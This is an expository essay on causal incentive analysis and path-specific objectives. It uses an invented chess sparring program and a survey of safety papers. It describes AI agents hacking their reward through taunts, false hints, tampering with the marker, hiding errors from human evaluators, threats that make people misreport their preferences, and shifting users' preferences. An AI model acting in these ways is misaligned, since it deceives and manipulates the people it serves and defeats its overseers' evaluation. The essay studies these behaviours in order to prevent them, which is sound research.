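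*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat and tries to maximise the user's fitness. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on how active the user is. The program can't observe activity, only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has arrows from activity to step count and fitness, from step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness. The arrows don't show how strong these effects are, so the designer has to add probabilities for every node except the decision before calculating anything.

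### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which is a reason for an agent to influence a variable because doing so changes its reward. The reward has to depend on the variable, and the agent's decision has to be able to affect the variable. An older definition left out the second condition. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that the older definition implied a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

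Let U be the reward, X the variable and o what the agent observes before it decides. For an alternative decision d, let X_d be the value X would have if the agent chose d. U(X_d) is then the reward if X took that value while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal strategy, there is some o and some d for which

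E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E stands for the expected value.

In the invented chess example, the program does best by steering towards forks and taunting, which produces 10.6 errors per session. Let X be the trainee's composure and d the decision to steer without taunts. The trainee would then be calm but face the same mix of positions, so the expected reward would be 5.6. Since this differs from 10.6, the program has an instrumental control incentive on composure. If X is instead the mix of positions and d is ordinary play, the expected reward is 7.6, so the program has this incentive on the mix of positions too.

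A designer without any numbers can use a test on the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → reward

with all the arrows pointing the same way. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers creates the incentive. If the path breaks before X, the decision can't change X, and if it breaks after X, changing X makes no difference to the reward. So without a path, no numbers can create the incentive. For the other half of the proof, they showed how to choose numbers that create it in any diagram with such a path.

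The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole strategy, so a designer can also apply it to a long course.

### The sparring program's diagram

Suppose the sparring program earns a point for each error, and consider a single critical position. The program's action includes both its moves and its messages. The diagram has arrows from

- the action to the position, to the trainee's beliefs about the position, to the trainee's composure and to the marking;
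- the position to the trainee's beliefs, to their composure and to the error;
- the trainee's skill, beliefs and composure to the error;
- the error to the marking, and the marking to the reward.

In the invented example, the program has no access to the marking engine, so the diagram would have no arrow from the action to the marking. The diagram does include that arrow when opponents write their own tests or have to convince a human rater.

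The diagram has six paths from the action to the reward. The first five in the table all continue from the error through the marking to the reward.

| Path | Example | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Action → position → error | The program steers towards a knight fork | Yes |
| Action → position → beliefs → error | It leaves a pawn that looks free | Yes |
| Action → position → composure → error | It lets the trainee build a winning position, then wins with a trap | No, if the aim is to upset |
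| Action → beliefs → error | It sends a false hint | No |
| Action → composure → error | It sends a taunt | No |
| Action → marking → reward | It changes the engine's settings so that good moves count as errors | No |

The trainee's skill isn't on any of these paths, because the program can't make the trainee weaker within one position, even though it would earn more from a weaker one. Over a whole course it can, so the diagram gains a path from the action through skill to later errors. The program that disguises its knight forks uses this path.

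Removing the chat window deletes the arrows from the action to beliefs and composure, but leaves the path from the action through the position to composure.

The program can affect the learner's beliefs by setting a trap, which the designer wants, or by sending a false hint, which the designer doesn't want. The test gives the same result in both cases because it applies to variables, not to the paths by which the program reaches them. The designer therefore has to look at whole paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes rewards that count only some of them.

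### Diagrams for the other rewards

Rewarding regret adds a node to the diagram for the best achievable result, with one arrow from the position to that node and another from the node to the reward. The unwanted paths all remain, so taunts still raise the reward by making the trainee do worse while the best achievable result stays the same.

The diagram doesn't show the main advantage of regret, which is that hopeless positions earn nothing. A hopeless position lowers both the trainee's result and the best achievable result, and the two effects on the reward cancel. Whether they cancel depends on the sizes of the effects, but the diagram shows only which effects exist. If the designer estimates the best result from a second player, as Dennis and colleagues did, this adds an unwanted path from the program's action through the second player's result to the reward. The program can use this path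 by coordinating with that player.

Rewarding corrections adds a second choice of move after the program's comment. This creates a path the designer wants, from the comment through the trainee's beliefs to the second choice. But all six earlier paths still lead to the reward, because the first choice has to be wrong before anyone can correct it. The path through the marking also becomes easier to use if the marker is a person, because a comment could persuade them that a sound first choice was wrong.

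Rewarding net progress changes the diagram the most. The reward now comes from two tests, and no arrow runs to it from errors in the games between them, so a taunt in the middle of the course does not raise the reward through the error it causes. The new unwanted paths lead to the tests, for example through the trainee's composure on the day of the first test or through lessons that cover only the tested topics. If an examiner gives the first test before the program has any contact with the trainee, every path through the first score disappears.

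A path also doesn't show which way the program would push. If the program is rewarded for net progress, the trainee's composure can affect the scores on both tests, but the program gains when the trainee is rattled during the first test and calm during the last. A designer who removed every path through composure would also remove the program's reason to keep the trainee calm.

### From a possible incentive to behaviour

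Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The chess program's diagram looks the same whether taunts raise the trainee's error rate by 25 percentage points or by 0.1.

The test also can't predict whether training will find an unwanted path, because the definition concerns optimal strategies, which a real program may never learn. Farquhar and colleagues applied the test to ordinary reinforcement learning and to MONA, their method of rewarding one step at a time. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits the incentive to the current step. In their experiments, the ordinarily trained agents did act on the wider incentive, but the researchers had built the tasks to contain a loophole worth finding, so the results don't show how often training finds one elsewhere.

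The same analysis shows that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive may not prevent the behaviour, since a model may have picked up a tendency to cheat from another part of its training.

The analysis depends on the diagram being correct. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing has no direct effect on another, and that assumption may be wrong. If the designer forgets that the position affects composure, removing the chat window will seem to close every path through composure. Everitt and colleagues reply that many arrows follow from the designer's own choices. That is true of the arrow from the marking to the reward, which the designer wrote, but the arrows between a trainee's beliefs, composure and errors are guesses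 about psychology. Effects that change over time, such as a trainee getting used to taunts, are also hard to represent in these diagrams.

A system can cause harm as a *side effect*, without having an incentive to cause it. Suppose a chess program is rewarded only for how highly an engine rates the program's moves. Its strong play may upset every trainee, but the causal diagram has no path from a trainee's composure to the reward, so the program has no instrumental control incentive on composure. A designer who checked only for such paths would miss this harm.

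An incentive also differs from an intention. Suppose a program steers towards forks, and losing pieces slightly upsets the trainee, who then makes a few more errors. The program has an incentive on the trainee's composure because the extra errors raise its reward. But if it would steer the same way with a trainee who never got upset, it isn't steering in order to upset anyone. Everitt and colleagues compare their concept of an incentive with a definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which includes only the variables that determine what the best strategy does. Everitt and colleagues consider that definition more refined than their own concept but not properly formalised.

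### When a person's response sets the reward

When pupils rate a tutor, a short causal path runs from the tutor's actions through the pupils' beliefs to its reward. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) gives the example of a software agent that installs graphics card drivers. Two of its attempts contain an error, but the agent hides the error in one of them. The human evaluator thinks that attempt is better and so rewards the agent for the deception.

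*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this kind of influence *feedback tampering* and suggests having one person talk to the agent and another evaluate it. The path through the first person's beliefs would then end before the reward, but another path would run through whatever the evaluator reads. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a user's values, and uses *feedback gaming* for getting a good rating from a user without making the user any better off.

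Some systems also learn from people what their goal should be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push it towards a goal the agent prefers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutoring system asks a pupil whether to work on fractions or decimals, and is then scored on the pupil's choice. If the tutor doesn't try to influence the pupil, the pupil will choose decimals, and the lessons will be worth 2 points for decimals and 10 for fractions. If the tutor spends part of the lesson persuading the pupil to choose fractions, the lessons will be worth 1 point for decimals and 8 for fractions. Persuasion makes the lessons worse for both goals, but the tutor scores 8 points instead of 2. The paper proves that riggable processes can lead to this result. Its strictest condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning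 that the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

An agent can also gain by manipulating the person who trains a different agent. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI agent, that produce two types of vaccine. A team's reward is

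θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type and θ is the person's preference for the first type. The people say which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the best response for the person on the other team is to give in and misreport their preference. The second agent then learns the wrong goal.

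Ward and colleagues' remedy is to have agents assume that people want similar things, with values of θ that differ by less than 1/18. This limit follows from the rewards. Fifty of each type is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which exceeds 50 only if θ is above 5/9. If the two people prefer different types, one θ is above ½ and the other is below it, so a gap of less than 1/18 keeps both too close to ½ for 90 of one type to be the better choice. An honest answer from the other team's person therefore helps the first agent choose, and a threat would destroy that information.

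Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's 2022 Alignment Forum post of the same title, asked whether this was only a temporary solution, since an agent that has learned all it can about its goal no longer has a use for honest answers. Ward and colleagues also list this drawback, and add that the assumption may be false. Similarly, a tutor that asks a pupil what they find hard would have a reason to want honest answers only until it knows.

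### People who change

The formal work so far treats a person's preferences as fixed, though the person may report them falsely. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study programs that change the preferences themselves. A program that recommends posts to maximise clicks over a long period has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Similarly, a tutor could make a pupil fond of easy exercises.

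Carroll and colleagues propose predicting such shifts before anyone uses the program. They train a model on records of past users, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new program and under one that recommends at random. Their measure adds up, over all the items a user chooses,

value to the user as influenced − value to the user as they would otherwise have been

A large total means that the user enjoys things they wouldn't have chosen for themselves. In Carroll and colleagues' tests on simulated users, a program trained for long-term engagement scored 35 percent worse on their evaluation than a short-sighted one, which scored 40 percent worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The researchers admit that the measure will also penalise some harmless shifts.

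In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine whose judgement should count when a person changes. In one example, a program can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's present self rates the first step at −100, but his later self rates each further step at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the total becomes positive at the third step, so a program that plans that far ahead will convert him. A shorter planning horizon prevents this but encourages clickbait, whose harm appears only later. As with taunts and disguised forks, no single horizon removes every bad incentive.

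They define an incentive to influence as existing when every optimal strategy makes the person develop differently from how that person would have developed without the program. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Any tutor whose best strategy changes what the pupil cares about would have this incentive.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, and it can also leave the person with a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A program that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one. Another objective allows only strategies that every possible version of the person would rate at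 least as highly as inaction, but in some of their examples only inaction meets this standard.

Designers sometimes influence people's feedback on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to make people's judgements fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. In one experiment, they trained some participants to compare an agent's attempts by regret and others by the reward collected, alongside a control group. In a causal diagram, the designer acts through the same arrow into the evaluator's judgement that a manipulative tutor would use.

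Economists have studied how people influence others through explanations. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, reports that an experiment by Barron and Fries found people can change what others do by proposing an interpretation of data that both can see. The review also covers models of *causal persuasion*, in which a better-informed party tries to reverse someone's belief about which of two things, such as education and salary, causes the other. A chess tutor could do this with a complete and accurate record of a pupil's games. If the pupil thinks longest in bad positions, the tutor can say that slow play causes the losses, and the pupil will start to hurry.

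## Rewarding only the permitted causal paths

Six causal paths lead from the sparring program's action to its reward, and the designer wants only two of them. The designer can't always remove the others, because an action can upset people however the causal diagram is drawn. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose changing the reward instead, using a *path-specific objective* that counts only an action's effects along permitted causal paths.

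They designed it for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One example is a person's political beliefs, which it may be unethical even to rank. Another is the code that calculates a reward, because an agent that alters the code also escapes any penalty for altering it. A trainee's composure seems delicate too, since few designers could say exactly how much frustration is good for someone.

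The calculation has four steps.

1. Mark part of the world as delicate, and call it Z.
2. Choose a default action, ā, that the program could have taken instead. For a whole course, choose a default policy.
3. Work out Z_ā, the value that Z would have had under the default.
4. Score the program's real action, a, as if Z had that value.

In symbols, where U is the reward and E the expected value,

ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z_a)]

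path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The program's real action doesn't affect Z_ā, so the program can't raise its score by changing Z. Strictly, calculating the path-specific effect of an action also involves subtracting the reward under the default action, but that amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which one is best.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā:

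- *policy baseline*: simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy, such as that of a silent chess engine;
- *state baseline*: use a rule for how Z usually develops, for example that trainees tire a little every half hour;
- *fixed state*: assume that Z stays as it is.

They consider the first option the most principled, but it needs a good simulation. Using a fixed state is the simplest option and works best when Z changes little.

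### Rescoring the taunts

Suppose the designer marks the trainee's composure as delicate and chooses silence as the default, so that the score always assumes a calm trainee.

| Program's behaviour | Errors that actually happen | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Taunting alone | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Steering alone | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Steering with taunts | 10.6 | 5.6 |

The designer has to estimate the last column, because counting errors in a session with both steering and taunts doesn't show how many a calm trainee would have made in the same 20 positions. The error rates for the estimate can come from the trainee's old games. At 40 percent for the 12 forks and 10 percent for the 8 other positions, a calm trainee would be expected to make 5.6 errors. Rewarding an opponent according to a learner's past error rates, mentioned earlier as a way to measure prior disposition,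 is therefore a simple path-specific objective.

Taunting no longer earns the program anything, so it has no incentive to upset the trainee. But the objective doesn't penalize taunts either. Steering with taunts scores the same as steering without them, even though the taunts still cause 5 errors. If the program picked up insults from its training text, this objective gives it no reason to stop using them.

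Any small benefit along a permitted path also makes taunting worthwhile again. Suppose the program mocks the trainee's kingside, the trainee moves pieces to defend it, and the share of forks rises from 60 to 61 percent. The score for steering with taunts becomes 20 × (0.61 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.10) = 5.66, so the program does better by taunting.

Deducting as little as 0.1 points from any session in which the program sends a message has the opposite effect, because the program then scores highest by staying silent. When the reward was the plain count of errors, the deduction had to exceed 5 points to achieve this. The deduction applies whatever the message says, so the designer doesn't need to recognise which messages are taunts. This approach suits a sparring program better than a tutor, which has to talk.

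Another way to break the tie is an *impact measure*, which penalizes the program for changing the trainee's composure from what it would otherwise have been. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent with an impact measure tries not to influence something, while an agent with a path-specific objective simply doesn't try to influence it. The penalty would discourage taunts, but it would also give the program a reason to manage the trainee's mood, perhaps by letting the trainee win whenever a loss might upset them.

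### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the reward is only 1. The short route is worth 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river.

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates each plan as if the person will stay put. Pushing then appears not to open the short way, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. A penalty of 11 for pushing would work just as well in a case this simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

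The researchers also gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident, then deliberately took the short way, which was now clear. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after deducting 11 for each push. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage, since the agent adapts to events without trying to bring them about. But the objective wouldn't give the agent any incentive to pull the person out of the river. Similarly, a sparring program trained this way would have no incentive to suggest a break after upsetting a trainee by accident.

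### Programs that change their own data

The second simulation comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A news site's program that predicts what users will click can become more accurate by improving its predictions of their existing behaviour, or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. The second is an example of *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a device that warns drivers of collisions is supposed to make collisions rarer.

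Krueger and colleagues found that a program can exploit such shifts even when its reward covers only the present. In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a whole point in the next round, so an agent rewarded only for the current round should defect, and agents trained individually with a standard method did. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These agents often learned to cooperate, because cooperators were in a better position at selection time.

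Selection among sparring programs weakens the case for rewarding each one a session at a time. Suppose a designer trains twenty programs and repeatedly copies the ones that record the most errors. Programs whose trainees have stayed weak will have more errors to record, so the selection may favour programs that keep their trainees weak, even though none was rewarded for doing so.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different agent benefits from its actions. For sparring programs, this would mean giving the trainee a different program each session. Context swapping greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when there were only 10 of them and selection happened after every step. It did not work well in the news simulation.

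That simulation has several types of users and articles. Users become more interested in whatever topics they are shown, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt marked users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a site may reasonably try to win loyalty through good service. They then used baseline interests in the score that decided which recommenders to copy.

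Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. The recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy, and the extra calculation added less than 15 percent to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but ended with more drift, because it made the recommender more accurate.

The drift never stopped, and even random recommendations caused some, because the researchers had assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it narrows their interests even when it isn't designed to.

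### When unmotivated influence does harm

Path-specific objectives make an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but can be fumbled with, or even used as a mallet, without opening. One bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

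The trainee's composure may well be unstable. The Leela odds bots send no taunts, but playing one can feel like playing while tired. A program that finds the forks a calm trainee misses will win many of the trainee's pieces, and that could upset the trainee as much as an insult.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised the more general problem that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state without any incentive to do so, if that state is statistically linked to the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. In chess, the positions a calm trainee is most likely to get wrong may also be the most humiliating. A program that selects positions for their difficulty will then humiliate the trainee about as reliably as one that selects them to humiliate.

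*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Blocking the path therefore rules out the intention, which matters if manipulation has to be intentional, but the agent can still upset a trainee without intending to. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers. They suggest adding other methods, but an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

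### Which parts of the learner should be delicate?

A tutor is supposed to change its pupil, whereas a recommender can do its job without changing what people like. If the designer rewards progress but marks everything about the pupil as delicate, the tutor gets the same score whatever it teaches. An obvious compromise is to permit effects on skill and block effects on composure and false beliefs.

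Rewarding only the permitted causal paths prevents some ways of faking progress. Suppose a tutor raises its reward from 10 to 25 by unsettling a pupil before the first test. If the designer scores both tests as if the pupil were calm, the reward returns to 10. But another hypothetical tutor, which taught the tested topics first, still gets 40 because it really did teach them.

When the program is rewarded for the trainee's errors, it is a mistake to also reward it for errors that come from its effects on skill, because a weaker trainee makes more of them. In the disguised-fork example, plain forks caused 4.8 errors in the first session and fewer in each later session, while disguised forks caused 3 in every session. Suppose the designer marks skill as delicate and scores errors as if it stayed at its starting level. Ten sessions of plain forks then score 48, and ten sessions of disguised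 forks score 30. The program does better by making the forks plain, and the trainee learns from them as a side effect. The designer should update the starting level during the course, or the program will keep drilling forks after the trainee has mastered them.

No planning horizon could discourage both disguised forks and taunts, because long horizons encouraged the forks and short ones encouraged the taunts. Holding skill fixed makes plain forks score higher at every horizon, so the designer can use a long one, where the risk of losing the trainee deters taunting.

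The designer can make that deterrent stronger by blocking single arrows in the diagram rather than whole variables. Suppose the score ignores the effect of composure on errors but counts its effect on whether the trainee comes back. Taunts then add nothing to the score and make future sessions less likely. With two sessions left, a taunt lowers the chance of a second session by 10 percentage points. That session is worth 5.6 errors, so the taunt reduces the expected score by 0.56. Steering without taunts therefore scores higher than steering with them, except in the last session, when the two still tie. However, if taunts make some trainees come back for revenge, the same arrow rewards taunting them.

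Acceptable false beliefs are harder to separate from unacceptable ones. A chess trap works because the trainee falsely believes a pawn is free, so a designer who marks all false beliefs as delicate also stops rewarding good traps. The designer can again block a single arrow, by scoring the program with its real moves but with silence in place of its messages. This keeps the reward for traps and removes it for false hints.

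That doesn't work for a tutor, because its explanations and false hints both affect the pupil's beliefs through the same arrow in the causal diagram. Marking the pupil's misconceptions as delicate would be worse, because it would remove the reward for teaching. The pupil in the correction ledger starts with 5 misconceptions. If the default is no lesson, the score is calculated as if all 5 remain, so a dishonest tutor gets no reward, but neither does an honest tutor who removes them.

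Deception in games poses a similar problem. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies path-specific objectives to two games in which one player can gain by misleading another. During training, the method stops the first player from influencing the second player's decision. In one of the games, a war game, the first player then gets only the reward that comes directly from its own decision, so it should learn to be honest. The same change would stop a poker coach from bluffing to win, even though the trainee needs practice against bluffs.

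Even composure isn't clearly separate from skill, because staying calm after a bad hand is part of playing poker well. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the diagram for a real training set-up. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also consider it an ethical decision what to call "delicate". For a trainee who has asked to practise against abusive opponents, composure would be one of the things to train.

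### Telling skill from composure

A designer who has separated the permitted causal paths from the forbidden ones still has to measure both. If a trainee misses 65 percent of forks, it may be impossible to tell from the moves alone whether they are a calm player who is bad at forks or an average player who is furious.

The trainee's error rate on other positions provides some evidence. In the invented example, taunts raise the error rate by the same amount on forks and elsewhere. If the trainee had only forgotten how to spot forks, the rate would have risen only on forks. But this comparison assumes that anger affects all positions equally. If angry players mostly stop checking for forks, anger and forgetting would produce the same record. A retest after a rest would distinguish them only if the effect of the taunts wears off.

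Carroll and colleagues faced this difficulty when they estimated how recommenders change preferences. Their model had no direct data on preferences. It was trained to predict which item a user would choose, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. In simulation, they could compare its estimates with the truth. On their combined score, where higher is better, the model's estimate was too high for a recommender trained for long-term engagement (8.9 against a true score of 6.3) and too low for the one penalised for shifting preferences (14.9 against 16.1), but it ranked the two correctly. Its predictions also remained fairly accurate when the researchers used a somewhat wrong formula, but real people may depart from the formula much further.

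Estimating skill and composure would need a similar formula that gives the chance of an error for each combination of the two. A designer could check whether the formula predicts a trainee's next moves, though nobody can check it against the trainee's true composure.

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can produce

The objective depends on combinations of events that can't happen together, so measuring composure perfectly wouldn't be enough. Suppose the program steers the game into a humiliating fork. The position affects the trainee's error both directly and through composure, and the designer permits only the direct effect. To score the move, the designer needs to know how the trainee would play in the humiliating position while feeling as they would have felt in the default position.

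Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if the action changes some variable that then affects the outcome along both a permitted path and a blocked one. The chess position is such a variable. With enough further assumptions, such as those a simulator builds in, the designer can calculate the effect anyway.

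The problem is smaller if only the program's messages affect composure. The designer can then play the same positions against similar trainees without messages and count their errors.

This problem is also smaller for an AI learner. The designer can save a copy of the learner before the session, run the default session on it, and then show it the position that the program actually created. If the learner is a language model, the designer replaces the real conversation with the default one and asks the same question. The combination that no person can experience is then just another input to the learner. The input might still be odd, for instance if the question refers to something said only in the real conversation.

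### Choosing what would have happened anyway

The choice of default made little difference in the news simulation, but it can determine which weaknesses a sparring program looks for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee misses 40 percent of forks when calm and 45 percent when angry, but errs in 20 percent of long defences when calm and 60 percent when angry. The program earns more reward from forks if the default is a silent opponent, and more from long defences if the default is a rude one. The rude default might be right for someone preparing to face rude opponents.

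The choice of default also needs a justification. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would develop if they could see and process all available content themselves. Nobody can do that, so Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender instead. In their tutorial slides, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) use the preferences a person would have after seeing safe content, which leaves the designer to decide what is safe.

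Skill may have no natural default. A trainee who plays random opponents learns something, one who stops playing gets worse, and one with an excellent coach improves quickly. If the designer bases the reward on the trainee's progress beyond a default, the standard for the program depends on which of these cases the designer chooses as the default.

### Earlier proposals and later uses

Several older safety proposals are path-specific objectives with particular baselines. Everitt and colleagues suggested learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding a recommender according to the frozen model, so the baseline is a fixed state. Similarly, a designer could save a copy of a chess program's marking engine before a session and use that copy to score the session. In *decoupled approval*, a method by Uesato and colleagues, the overseer rates a different action from the one the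 agent took, so the action can't influence its own rating. A tutor could give the pupil one explanation and have the pupil rate another that the tutor might have given.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also count context swapping as a restricted policy baseline. Swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because agents eventually return to environments they have already influenced. The environments also drift apart instead of being updated to match the starting point of each new decision, which the researchers think is why the method works badly over many steps.

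MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, limits an agent's incentives to the current step, whereas a path-specific objective removes, at every step, the incentive to control chosen variables. A designer could use both, with MONA to stop a sparring program from preserving the learner's weaknesses and a path-specific objective to stop it from benefiting from taunts within the session.

Later research has applied the idea mainly to other problems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that the idea covers *causal indifference*, an older proposal by Jessica Taylor for agents that people may need to switch off. A causally indifferent agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if it couldn't affect whether the instruction comes. A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* describes counterfactual planning, a related construction for agents that take many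 actions.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, counts only a handful of experimental studies that use this family of ideas. He explains that a designer needs either the agent's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how people change naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive. He adds that a system redesigned for better incentives might perform worse than the original.

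No known experiment has applied a path-specific objective to a tutor, a critic or a sparring opponent. It would be easiest to start with an AI learner, because the designer can save and restore it. One opponent could earn a point for each error its learner makes. A second opponent could earn a point for each error that a saved copy of its learner makes on the same questions without seeing the opponent's messages. The designer could then compare how often each opponent sends misleading or abusive messages, and how well each learner does afterwards on its own.
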